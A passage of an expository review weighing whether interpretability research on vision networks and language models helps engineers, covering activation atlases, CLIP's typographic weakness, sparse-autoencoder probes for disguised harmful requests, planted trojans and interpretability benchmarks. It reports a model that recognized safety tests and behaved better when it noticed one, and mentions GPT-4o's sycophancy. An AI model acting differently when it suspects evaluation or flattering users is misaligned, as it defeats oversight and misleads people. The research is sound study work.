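One of the earliest candidates was the activation atlas, published a year before *Zoom In* and based on the same network, InceptionV1. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded how strongly each neuron in a layer fired at one random position per photograph. Software arranged these records on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The researchers then divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and made a feature visualization of each average.

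They also estimated how much each set of activations supported each class:

support for a class = Σ (activation of a neuron × slope of the class score)

The sum runs over the layer's neurons, and the slope is how fast the class score rises with each neuron's activation. The researchers could see what the network used to tell two similar classes apart by comparing the cells that supported each one.

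One of the cells that favoured great white sharks over grey whales seemed to respond both to a shark's teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. This suggested that adding a baseball to a photograph of a whale would make the network classify it as a shark, and it did. With a larger baseball, the network classified the photograph as a baseball.

The team then tested ten such patches on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the network's answer to the predicted class in about 40% of cases, or 50% when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each picture. The researchers compared these results with those from patches of random noise, to check that the original patches weren't just covering up the evidence for the right answer.

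The patches are good evidence that the researchers had learned something about the network, because they used the map to predict a specific error before they saw it. They didn't trace any circuits, though. The map shows which combinations of neurons occur and roughly how they affect the output, but not how earlier layers compute them.

Carter and colleagues acknowledged that patches that software optimizes to fool a network work far more reliably, and they thought a different approach would probably be better for finding weaknesses systematically. They valued the map because it had revealed these errors before they knew to look for them. However, an engineer could probably have discovered without the map that the baseball works, though not why, by pasting one picture from each of the 1,000 classes onto 100 photographs of whales. That takes 100,000 runs, a modest amount of computing for a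 network as small as InceptionV1.

The researchers also called the maps inadequate for improving models, partly because people can learn little from comparing the maps of two slightly different networks. Engineers need to see how a change affects a model.

### Errors predicted from descriptions of neurons

Mu and Andreas made similar predictions from their automatic descriptions, which combine concepts with "and", "or" and "not". They described the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognize scenes. Allowing up to ten concepts per description raised the average IoU score from 0.059 to 0.099. They inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and 31% were polysemantic.

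For several kinds of scene, they then looked at the neurons with the largest weights to that scene's score. Many made sense, such as the neurons for houses and staircases that supported "fire escape". Others were signs of likely errors. One of the main neurons supporting "clean room" also detected ice and igloos, and adding an igloo to a picture of a corridor changed the answer to "clean room". A neuron supporting "swimming hole" responded to water that wasn't blue, and making the water blue changed the answer to "grotto".

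The pair tried the same pictures on three other networks trained on the same dataset. The blue water misled many of them, but the igloo did not do so consistently. The first error therefore probably reflects a bias in the training photographs, while the second is specific to one network. An engineer could use this distinction, since correcting the data should help with the first error but might not help with the second.

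Mu and Andreas's work comes closer to circuit analysis because it uses the weights between neurons and classes. However, these are only the last connections in the network, and software wrote the neuron descriptions. The published errors are also selected examples. When Mu and Andreas varied the size and position of the added objects, the igloo example was quite reliable, but another was less so.

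The pair's experiment with language shows that a simple alternative can be effective. They studied a model that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron fired when the second sentence contained the word "nobody" and pushed the model towards answering "contradiction", so adding the word could make the model wrongly report a contradiction.

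But earlier researchers had already found that "nobody" was among the words most closely tied to that label, using a statistic that anyone can calculate from the dataset without opening the model:

log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))]

The fraction shows how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance. If a third of all sentence pairs are contradictions, but 90% of the pairs containing a certain word are, the fraction is 0.9 / 0.333, or 2.7. The statistic reveals a shortcut that a model could learn from the data, and the neuron shows that this model learned it. An engineer could check whether the model learned the shortcut more directly by adding the word to some sentences.

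The descriptions also didn't reliably show engineers which neurons to trust. The scene network was more accurate when a well-described neuron was active (a correlation of 0.31), but the language model was less accurate (−0.60), because the descriptions that fitted its neurons well mostly described crude shortcuts. Mu and Andreas warned readers not to treat a description as proof of what causes a decision, or a missing description as proof that a model lacks a concept.

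### Written labels that fool CLIP

The best-known practical finding is that OpenAI's CLIP is easy to fool with written labels. If someone puts a label on an object, the model may name what the label describes instead of the object. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) showed in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that this happens because CLIP has neurons that respond to the same idea in several forms. One fires for a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man.

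To measure the effect, the team automatically added text to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often the model's answer changed to the intended class. They found some of the words to add by looking for neurons that were sensitive to text, and others by trying the names of all the ImageNet classes. Without added text, the model classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly.

| Intended class | How the team found the text | Success rate |
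|---|---|---|
| Waste container | Inspecting neurons | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | Trying class names | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | Inspecting neurons | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | Inspecting neurons | 36.4% |

The most successful of these four came from inspecting neurons, but the second most successful came from trying class names. Inspecting neurons had the advantage of revealing related words that are not class names. A dictionary search would also cover those words, and the team had already turned 10,000 English words into images for another measurement. Trying each word on 100 photographs would take a million runs, which is feasible for a company that trains such models.

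The idea for the attack may not have come from neurons either. In the contribution notes, Goh and colleagues credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that it was learning to read. He suggested the attacks after the discovery that CLIP used text to classify images. It is unclear from the notes how much the neurons contributed to that discovery. The neurons do help explain the weakness, since a neuron that responds equally to a thing and its name gives later layers no way to tell the two apart. The team found these neurons with feature visualization and dataset examples, without having to trace the circuits that produce their responses.

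Inspecting neurons also revealed biases. OpenAI's announcement, *Multimodal Neurons*, lists a Middle East neuron associated with terrorism, an immigration neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI suggested its tools could help practitioners find such associations before they cause harm.

Simpler methods could also have found some of CLIP's biases. Other image-labelling systems had already confused dark-skinned people with gorillas, so a careful engineer would have tested for that. Goh and colleagues also checked the association with terrorism by comparing CLIP's overall responses to images of words, rather than relying on a single neuron. The word closest to "terrorist", apart from words containing "terror", was "Muslims". That check is easy once someone suspects a particular bias, but looking through neurons can lead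 them to suspect it in the first place. The biases are therefore a better argument for the method than the written labels are.

Even if such an inspection found no problems, the model could still have some. CLIP could often recognize that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, but OpenAI could not find a San Francisco neuron, so an auditor who looked only at neurons would have missed this ability.

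### Edits and design hints

Researchers have also changed networks' predictions by altering neurons. In the dog-head circuit and the ski-resort experiment, removing certain neurons mainly damaged the predictions those neurons were supposed to support. In CLIP, Goh and colleagues instead raised the activation of neurons connected with emotions and confirmed that the model's score for the matching word went up.

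These edits test explanations but don't repair the network. An engineer usually wants to remove an error and leave everything else alone, which is harder when neurons are polysemantic. Removing the neuron for clean rooms and igloos might prevent the igloo error, but the network would also lose evidence it uses to recognize real clean rooms. To show that such an edit is worthwhile, researchers would have to measure both effects and compare the result with training the network on a few corrected examples.

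The Circuits thread also offered hints for designing networks. It reported that related features tend to gather in the same branch of a layer, as Bozoukov later found with sparse autoencoders, so designers might deliberately give different kinds of feature their own branches. Another article described weight banding, horizontal stripes in the weights of the last convolutional layer of several image networks. The researchers linked it to a later step that averages each neuron's activations over the whole image and so discards their position. Designers might look for a better way to preserve positional information. Both ideas are plausible, but an engineer would need evidence that a network built on them was more accurate or needed less compute.

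### Understanding first, use later

Defenders can reply that the circuits researchers were trying to understand a network, not build tools, and had told readers to expect exploratory work. Potts (2025) makes a broader version of this case in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, written for a meeting of interpretability researchers organized by Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company. Potts notes that people dismissed number theory as irrelevant until modern encryption depended on it, and that neural networks themselves spent years out of favour. These examples are selective, like a page of hand-picked neurons, because they leave out the obscure fields that never became useful.

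Potts also argues that interpretability has already improved models. In the example closest to the vision work, Zeiler and Fergus developed a new way to look inside image networks in 2013 and used it to find a state-of-the-art ImageNet classifier. He also cites register tokens, which improved vision transformers, and induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The discovery of induction heads led to better versions of a rival type of language model.

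These cases show that looking inside a network can lead to better engineering, which contradicts Segerie's rule in its strongest form. They are weaker support for vision circuit analysis. Zeiler and Fergus worked years before the Circuits thread, and the research on induction heads, which partly grew out of that thread, is about language models. Potts also counts informal analysis guided by intuition as interpretability. Few would deny that the field is useful when defined that broadly, but Casper asked whether careful reverse-engineering achieves more than informal analysis.

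Potts is much less optimistic about safety. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. According to Potts, people noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis. "I still don't have a success story to point to here," he wrote. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

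### Sparse autoencoders against a simpler detector

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a direct test of whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were useful. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step towards understanding models, SAEs should already help with some ordinary task. They chose detecting harmful requests to a chat model, including requests disguised to get past its safeguards.

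The simple competitor was a linear probe, which calculates

score = b + Σ wᵢ · hᵢ

where hᵢ are the model's activations in one layer and training on labelled examples sets the weights wᵢ and the constant b. The probe can use every activation. The SAE versions used the same kind of sum, but over only one or a few of the features that the SAE had found. Smith and colleagues expected this restriction to help with unfamiliar requests, because a detector with few features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

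They used Gemma 2, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters, and 4,046 training examples. The main test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with disguises absent from the detectors' training data. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in an alarming sentence.

The team scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. A detector using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE detectors fitted it well but did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar requests, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

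The problem was partly that the SAEs lost information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations, the probe's score fell by 0.048 on unfamiliar requests but by less than 0.001 on the training data. Harmful intent may also be a bad fit for SAEs, because it might not be a simple combination of a few features. Smith and colleagues admitted that in hindsight they were unsure whether even a perfect SAE should have won.

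SAEs helped the team clean up its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this kind of clue before the final comparison. Removing it probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison understates the SAEs' value.

But this advantage also shrank when researchers looked for alternatives. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods, such as reading the texts that most activate a linear probe, could identify accidental patterns and poor-quality data about as well as sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team described being "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" that disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

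These two studies are not independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both, but both had put a lot of effort into SAEs and had reason to hope for the opposite result. Smith and colleagues also cite some contrary evidence from a study by Bricken and colleagues, which found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse. Even so, the DeepMind team made basic SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in it. They kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexplained failures.

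### Choosing problems by their usefulness

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind turned this experience into a general policy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025. The paper advised researchers to start from a problem that matters for AI safety, pick a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first, developing more complicated ones only if those fail. The team wanted to judge ambitious reverse-engineering, like everything else, by whether it helps with a task.

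Its main example came from Anthropic. In that company's safety tests, the misbehaviour rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers partly removed this awareness by steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs:

h′ = h − α · (h₁ − h₂)

Here h is the model's activations, h₁ and h₂ are its activations on two prompts that differ mainly in whether they suggest a test, and α sets the strength of the change. After steering, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%.

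This is a success for working inside a model, because studying behaviour alone had led to the wrong answer. It also supports the critics of circuit analysis. The best method needed only one pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better. Hendrycks and Hiscott had recommended methods of this kind, which read and change patterns across many neurons without explaining how the network produces them. Anthropic's researchers had no detailed account of how the model recognized tests.

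Google DeepMind lists other successes from 2025, including using SAEs to discover that a language model plans ahead and to help extract a goal that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. However, an ordinary search for text with a similar meaning was also a good baseline for finding the hidden goal.

The team said that complete or nearly complete explanations of networks still seemed far out of reach, but did not call for an end to ambitious reverse-engineering. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, summarized Nanda's view more bluntly, saying the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent researchers work on the new approach.

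One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can predict the uses of the most important discoveries. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have foreseen how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Nanda's team allows curiosity-driven work, but recommends setting a time limit (its own aim is two weeks) and then finding a task to check any insight. Under this policy, the circuits researchers, who spent months on curve detectors, would have had to find a practical test early on or move to something else.

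### From language models back to vision

DeepMind's experiment tested SAE features as detectors of one concept in a language model. It is not direct evidence about the work on InceptionV1, because it did not examine neurons in an image classifier or try to trace a circuit. A comparable test for vision would train a linear probe and a detector built from a few SAE features on the same labelled photographs, then compare how well each recognized the same thing in drawings or in photographs from another source.

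The division of labour between the methods probably carries over. An engineer who knows what to look for and has labelled examples should train a detector for it. Searching through neurons or SAE features makes more sense when nobody knows what the problem is. The better vision examples fit this pattern, since people looking through activation atlases and CLIP's neurons came across errors and biases they had not set out to find.

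Engineers have different alternatives with InceptionV1, though. They can't question it or read its written reasoning, as they can with a language model, but it is small enough to run on millions of altered photographs. That makes trial and error a strong alternative to studying its neurons. The Sonnet case also depended on a model that behaved differently when it recognized a test. An image classifier like InceptionV1 can't recognize a test, so engineers have less reason to look inside it for faults that ordinary testing would miss.

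## Should this research be judged by benchmarks, and what have benchmarks shown?

One way to judge circuit analysis is by whether it helps engineers. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues had proposed judging it by whether its claims about a network are true. They wrote that interpretability had no agreed objects of study, methods or ways to evaluate results. They compared it to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described as a field without a paradigm, where researchers share no framework for deciding which questions to ask and what counts as an answer.

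### Interpretability as a natural science

Deep learning researchers often wanted to judge this research by benchmarks, which are standard tasks with scores for comparing methods. Specialists in human-computer interaction preferred user studies, such as experiments in which people predict a neuron's responses. Olah and colleagues suggested treating a network as biologists treat an organism. Researchers would make factual claims about it and require them to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could show them to be wrong.

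They thought this approach was rare because it is hard to say anything reliably true about a whole network. Because circuits are small, they avoid this difficulty. Researchers can test an account of a circuit by editing the circuit's weights, and if the circuit is small enough, they can predict the result with algebra.

Suppose a neuron's weighted sum is 2a − 3b − 1, where a is the activation of a wheel detector and b is the activation of a fur detector. If both activations are 1, the sum is −2 and the neuron does not fire. Setting the fur weight to zero should raise the sum to 1 and make the neuron fire. If the neuron still does not fire, the account of the circuit is wrong.

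The calculation doesn't show that the first input detects wheels or that the neuron matters to the network's answer. Olah and colleagues accepted that claims about circuits cover much less than claims about a model's behaviour.

They answered the worry that their work was too qualitative by pointing out that the discovery of cells was a qualitative result and changed biology. By their account, the microscope languished as a scientific tool for around fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell.

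The example shows that research can matter without numbers. But like Potts's examples, it was chosen because it succeeded, so it is not evidence that circuits will matter as cells did. The history of cells also shows why pictures are not enough. Schwann's third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was the one that proved badly wrong. Biologists abandoned it when they found that cells come from the division of other cells. They needed observations that could distinguish between the two accounts, and critics were asking the circuits researchers for the same kind of evidence.

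### What counts as a testable claim

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, then at Facebook AI Research, also wanted falsifiable claims but thought interpretability researchers seldom made them. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, which appeared seven months after *Zoom In*, they accepted intuition as a starting point but objected to research that stops there. They listed *Zoom In* among works whose claims rest solely on visualization or other qualitative properties. That is unfair to the work on curve detectors, which included drawn stimuli and a hand-written copy of the detectors, but it is more accurate for the car detector.

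Their main warning came from saliency methods, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led to a network's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and coworkers replaced networks' weights with random ones and found that many of these methods still produced nearly the same highlights. The highlights often resembled the output of a simple edge detector, and had looked convincing because edges also stand out to people.

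Leavitt and Morcos also borrowed an example of how an optimized image can mislead. Imagine a neuron that responds to random static, in which each pixel differs from grey by a random, normally distributed amount. The single most probable image is plain grey, because zero is the most likely difference for each pixel, so optimization might produce a grey square. But actual static looks nothing like a grey square. If the picture has n pixels and each typically differs from grey by 1, its total distance from plain grey is about

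√(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √n

For 10,000 pixels, almost every sample of static lies at a distance of about 100, so the "best" image for the neuron is unlike anything that makes it fire in practice.

Leavitt and Morcos rewrote one hypothesis several times to show what a better claim looks like. The first version, that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of how networks function, is too vague to refute. A slightly better version predicts that such neurons exist, but finding some would reveal little about what they do. The next version predicts that removing them will lower the network's accuracy.

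The strongest version of the hypothesis uses curves as its example. If the network depends on selective neurons, removing curve-selective neurons should lower accuracy on images that contain curves, such as pictures of round objects, and removing the most selective ones should lower it most. Under the rival hypothesis, the network relies more on combinations of neurons, so silencing a curve direction spread over many neurons should lower accuracy more than silencing single neurons.

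*Zoom In* gives seven arguments for curve detectors, but none is an experiment of this kind, because none measures how much the network's accuracy depends on those neurons. Removing the dog-head detector came closer, because the researchers' account of the circuit implied which animals the network would get wrong.

More recent work does somewhat better on falsifiability. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies Leavitt and Morcos's standard to causal and mechanistic research and rates the hypotheses in that research as weakly to moderately falsifiable. It adds that a falsifiable claim about a fault in a model needs a stable part to intervene on, predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure. The dog-head test had a predicted effect, but the published account doesn't state how many errors would have confirmed or refuted the explanation.

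### Casper's case for benchmarks

Casper thought falsifiability was necessary but not enough, since a claim can be precise and true without being useful. As an example, he gave some of his own earlier research, which had judged groups of neurons only by indirect measures, with no practical task.

Casper objected to evaluation by intuition partly because of how it affects the field. If researchers reward explanations that feel satisfying, they will favour methods that explain mechanisms people can easily grasp. If they also publish their best examples, they will favour methods that perform well in the best case, although safety depends on the average or worst case. Casper connected this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

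To avoid hand-picking bad examples, he looked up every paper with "interpretability" in its title at NeurIPS 2021, one of the largest AI conferences. He found four and judged that none had connected its method to anything of practical value. The sample is tiny, had only one judge, and provides little evidence about circuits in particular, but he did explain how he chose it.

Casper proposed that an interpretation should help people or software predict how a network will handle new inputs, control the network by changing its parameters, or replace it with a simpler program. The curve researchers' hand-written detector was a small step towards replacement. Researchers also correctly predicted that adding a baseball to a picture of a whale would make a network label it a shark, though they used an activation atlas instead of a circuit. A benchmark would go further by comparing rival methods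 on the same problems, which the methods' inventors had not picked.

But benchmarks can also mislead. Their designers decide what counts as success, and researchers may learn to raise the score without understanding networks any better, an example of Goodhart's law. A benchmark of simple tasks would have the same bias towards simple mechanisms that Casper criticized. A correct explanation could also score poorly because it doesn't help with the chosen task.

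The right test depends on the claim. Experiments on InceptionV1's weights can settle whether it detects curves in the way the original researchers described, which a contest to find bugs cannot do. A true account of curve detection doesn't make anyone safer by itself, so Casper's standard is hard to avoid when researchers claim that their methods will make AI systems safer.

### Planted flaws

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced their own benchmark in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted flaws in an image classifier and measured whether interpretability tools helped people find them. The flaws were trojans, which make a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears. The researchers knew every trigger, so they could tell whether an interpretation was right, whereas nobody has a complete list of an ordinary network's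 faults to check against.

They planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 by training it further on ImageNet photographs, a small fraction of which had wrong labels. For each patch trojan, they pasted the patch into one photograph in 3,000 and changed the label. The training lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.9 percentage points. The table gives an example of each type of trojan.

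| Type of trigger | Example | Network's wrong answer | How often it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the picture | Smiley emoji | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Style applied to the whole picture | Elephant skin | Ice cream | 100% |
| Object already in the picture | Fork | Cicada | 30.8% |

The team tested nine methods that create or assemble images to reveal what a network responds to, including four versions of feature visualization. Each method supplied ten images for each trojan. For each method, a separate group of 100 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

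No method helped people succeed more than half the time on average, and none worked for the style triggers. The better methods mostly came from research on fooling networks, such as adjusting an image generator until its pictures caused the wrong answer. One version of feature visualization, applied to the output neuron for the wrong answer, was also among the best. The other three versions did poorly, including both that constructed images the way the 2017 article did.

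In the result most relevant to circuits, feature visualizations of neurons inside the network helped people less than visualizations of the output neuron. For each trojan, the researchers doubled the activation of every neuron in the second-to-last layer, one at a time, while the network processed ordinary photographs. They then showed people visualizations of the ten neurons that most raised the score of the wrong answer. Casper and colleagues suggested that the network recognizes triggers through patterns across many neurons, and that pictures of several neurons introduce distractions.

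The way they picked neurons may also have contributed to the poor result. A neuron that responds only to a smiley emoji has zero activation on nearly all ordinary photographs, so doubling its activation there changes nothing. The procedure could therefore miss the neuron that mattered and choose neurons that respond to a bullfrog's normal features. Someone tracing the circuit would look at the weights into the bullfrog neuron, which don't depend on what the photographs contain. The result is good evidence against showing people a handful of neuron pictures, but weak evidence against tracing connections.

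The researchers also tested 16 saliency tools and gave them the advantage of pictures that contained the trigger. Most still struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector, which supports Leavitt and Morcos's complaint about these tools.

Casper and colleagues acknowledged that the benchmark has only 12 trojans and uses multiple-choice questions, so the results may depend on details of the survey. They noted that trojans also tend to create unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than real faults. They said it was unclear how much failing the benchmark should count against a tool.

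### An open competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest that used the same trojans. Entrants first had to develop a new method for helping people identify the 12 known triggers, and beat the previous record of 49%. People chose from eight options, so if they guessed whenever they didn't recognize a trigger, a score of 49% means they recognized it about 42% of the time. Yun and coworkers set a new record by modifying one of the generator methods, but style triggers remained hard to identify.

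Entrants could also use any method to find four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

| Entrant | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|
| Nicolson | 4 |
| Yun and coworkers | 4 |
| Moore and coworkers | 3 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | 3 |
| Nguyen | 1 |

Nicolson's method needed no pictures of the triggers. It used CLIP to convert a word into a direction v in the activations of the network under study. It then calculated how sensitive a class was to that word:

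sensitivity = Σ vᵢ · sᵢ

Here sᵢ is how fast the class's score rises with activation i. To find the trojans automatically, Nicolson compared the flawed network with an ordinary one trained on ImageNet. If the flawed network's "lawn mower" score was much more sensitive to "spoon" than the ordinary network's, a spoon was probably the trigger.

This shows that looking at a network's activations can help people find a fault. However, both entrants who found all four triggers compared the network with a clean one. An engineer may not have a clean network, because a fault from the original training data could be present in every version of the model.

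Casper and colleagues took the results as encouraging evidence that vision interpretability tools could be a practical way to find objects that make networks fail. The contest is weaker evidence about circuit analysis because no entrant traced a circuit, although the rules for the secret triggers allowed it.

### Scoring descriptions of neurons

Other benchmarks test whether software can describe what a component does. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built one, *FIND*, from more than 2,000 functions with known behaviour, and had language models work out what each function did. Some functions are mathematical formulas, and others change strings of letters or look up facts. Still others imitate neurons by responding to words related to a concept such as road transport, and some of these respond to two unrelated concepts, like a polysemantic neuron.

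The best system was an agent based on GPT-4 that chose inputs, observed the outputs and revised its hypotheses, much as MAIA later did with pictures. It failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. For the functions that imitate neurons, the researchers gave the agent's description to another language model, which had to pick the matching word out of three. The agent scored 56% on this test, compared with 33% for guessing.

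The agent often began with common words such as "apple" or "dog" and never came across an unusual concept. When the researchers gave it a few examples to start from, including two relevant ones, its score rose to 89%. Agents also missed exceptions, such as when a function that names a country's capital fails for countries on one continent. Schwettmann and colleagues tested the language models of 2023, so today's agents may do much better. FIND doesn't test image networks or circuit tracing, because the agent sees only a function's inputs and outputs.

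*CoSy* tests descriptions of real vision neurons. Software generates pictures from each description and measures whether they activate the neuron more than a control set of ordinary photographs does. One of its scores, like the one in Google DeepMind's comparison of detectors for harmful requests, is based on pairs, here of one generated picture and one photograph. The score is the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the neuron more. If the generated pictures give activations of 3 and 5 and the photographs give 1 and 4, the generated picture has the higher activation in three of the four possible pairs, for a score of 0.75. A description that has nothing to do with the neuron should score about 0.5.

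The table shows average scores for 50 randomly chosen neurons in the second-to-last layer of three networks trained on ImageNet. INVERT picks the label that best separates images that excite a neuron from those that don't.

| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

MILAN did fairly well when its designers compared its phrases with human ones, but here it scored close to chance. It often gave vague descriptions such as "white areas", which are also hard for an image generator to draw. INVERT has an advantage because it chooses its labels using the same kind of score. Both cases show how much a method's ranking can depend on the measure.

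In a ResNet18, scores were generally lower for neurons in earlier layers, where hand analysis of InceptionV1 had gone furthest. The designers used InceptionV1 only to check the benchmark. For 50 of its output neurons, the correct class names scored 0.99 and random names scored 0.48. The scores clearly separate correct labels from unrelated ones, but they may not separate precise labels from rough ones. For example, the label "curve" could score well for a neuron that responds to curves in only one orientation, because the comparison is with ordinary photographs instead of other curves.

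Researchers still use the benchmark. *LINE* (2026) presents a newer method for describing vision neurons that, like the benchmark, generates pictures of candidate concepts. This similarity makes Goodhart's law a practical concern. A method that keeps the labels whose generated pictures activate a neuron is likely to score well on a benchmark that checks generated pictures, even if those labels fit real photographs less well.

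### A benchmark for circuits

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores circuits. It cites *Zoom In* for the idea of a circuit, but it tests only language models, and its circuits are made of larger components such as attention heads, which move information between words.

The benchmark has four tasks, including arithmetic and identifying who receives an object in a short sentence. Interpretability researchers had studied two of the tasks extensively. Mueller and colleagues chose the other two because researchers had studied them little or not at all, which makes it harder for a method to succeed just by being tuned to familiar problems. They also keep some test examples private.

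For each circuit, the test replaces everything outside it with activations from an altered input. Its faithfulness is

f = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

where each term measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the alternative. A score of 1 means that the circuit's preference is as strong as the full model's. The researchers measure this at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and calculate the area under the resulting curve.

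Suppose two methods both reach a faithfulness of 0.8, one by keeping 10% of the model's connections and the other by keeping 50%. If we plot faithfulness against the share of connections kept, and draw straight lines from each method's point to 0 for the empty circuit and 1 for the full model, the areas under the lines are 0.85 and 0.65. The first method scores higher because its circuit is smaller but equally faithful.

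A second score measures how far the faithfulness curve is from 1 in either direction. A circuit that omits parts working against the right answer could have a faithfulness of 1.2. This would raise the first score but count as an error in the second, because the circuit doesn't behave like the model.

The best methods either estimated each component's effect from gradients, as attribution patching does, or learned which connections to keep. In a separate track, Mueller and colleagues tested how well methods find where a model stores particular information. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the model's ordinary neurons, and the best method learned from examples of the information it should find.

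Later in 2025, researchers ran a competition on the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants found better circuits by combining several methods and filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. This improvement came within months of the benchmark's release, which supports Casper's argument that shared tests encourage progress. The search is automated, but people still have to work out what the circuits compute.

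### Where hand-made circuits stand

The table shows how much of the vision circuits work each benchmark covers.

| Benchmark | Uses image networks | Scores connections |
|---|---|---|
| Planted trojans and the 2024 competition | Yes | No |
| FIND | No | No |
| CoSy | Yes | No |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark | No | Yes |

None of these benchmarks tests circuit analysis of vision models, and their designers do not mention hand-made circuits among the methods they compared. A hand-traced circuit would also be hard to score on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, because the score covers circuits of many sizes and a person usually produces only one. The low scores for feature visualization therefore do not show that circuit tracing fails, since it has not yet been tested this way.

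Researchers could build a benchmark for vision circuits using existing methods. Mueller and colleagues trained a language model to use a circuit they had specified in advance, so they could check which connections each method got right. Someone could do the same with an image classifier, then compare how well automated methods and analysts who had not seen the design predict the effects of particular weight changes. This would test the claim in *Zoom In* that people who understand a circuit can predict the effect of editing it, and would give the kind of comparative score that Casper wanted.
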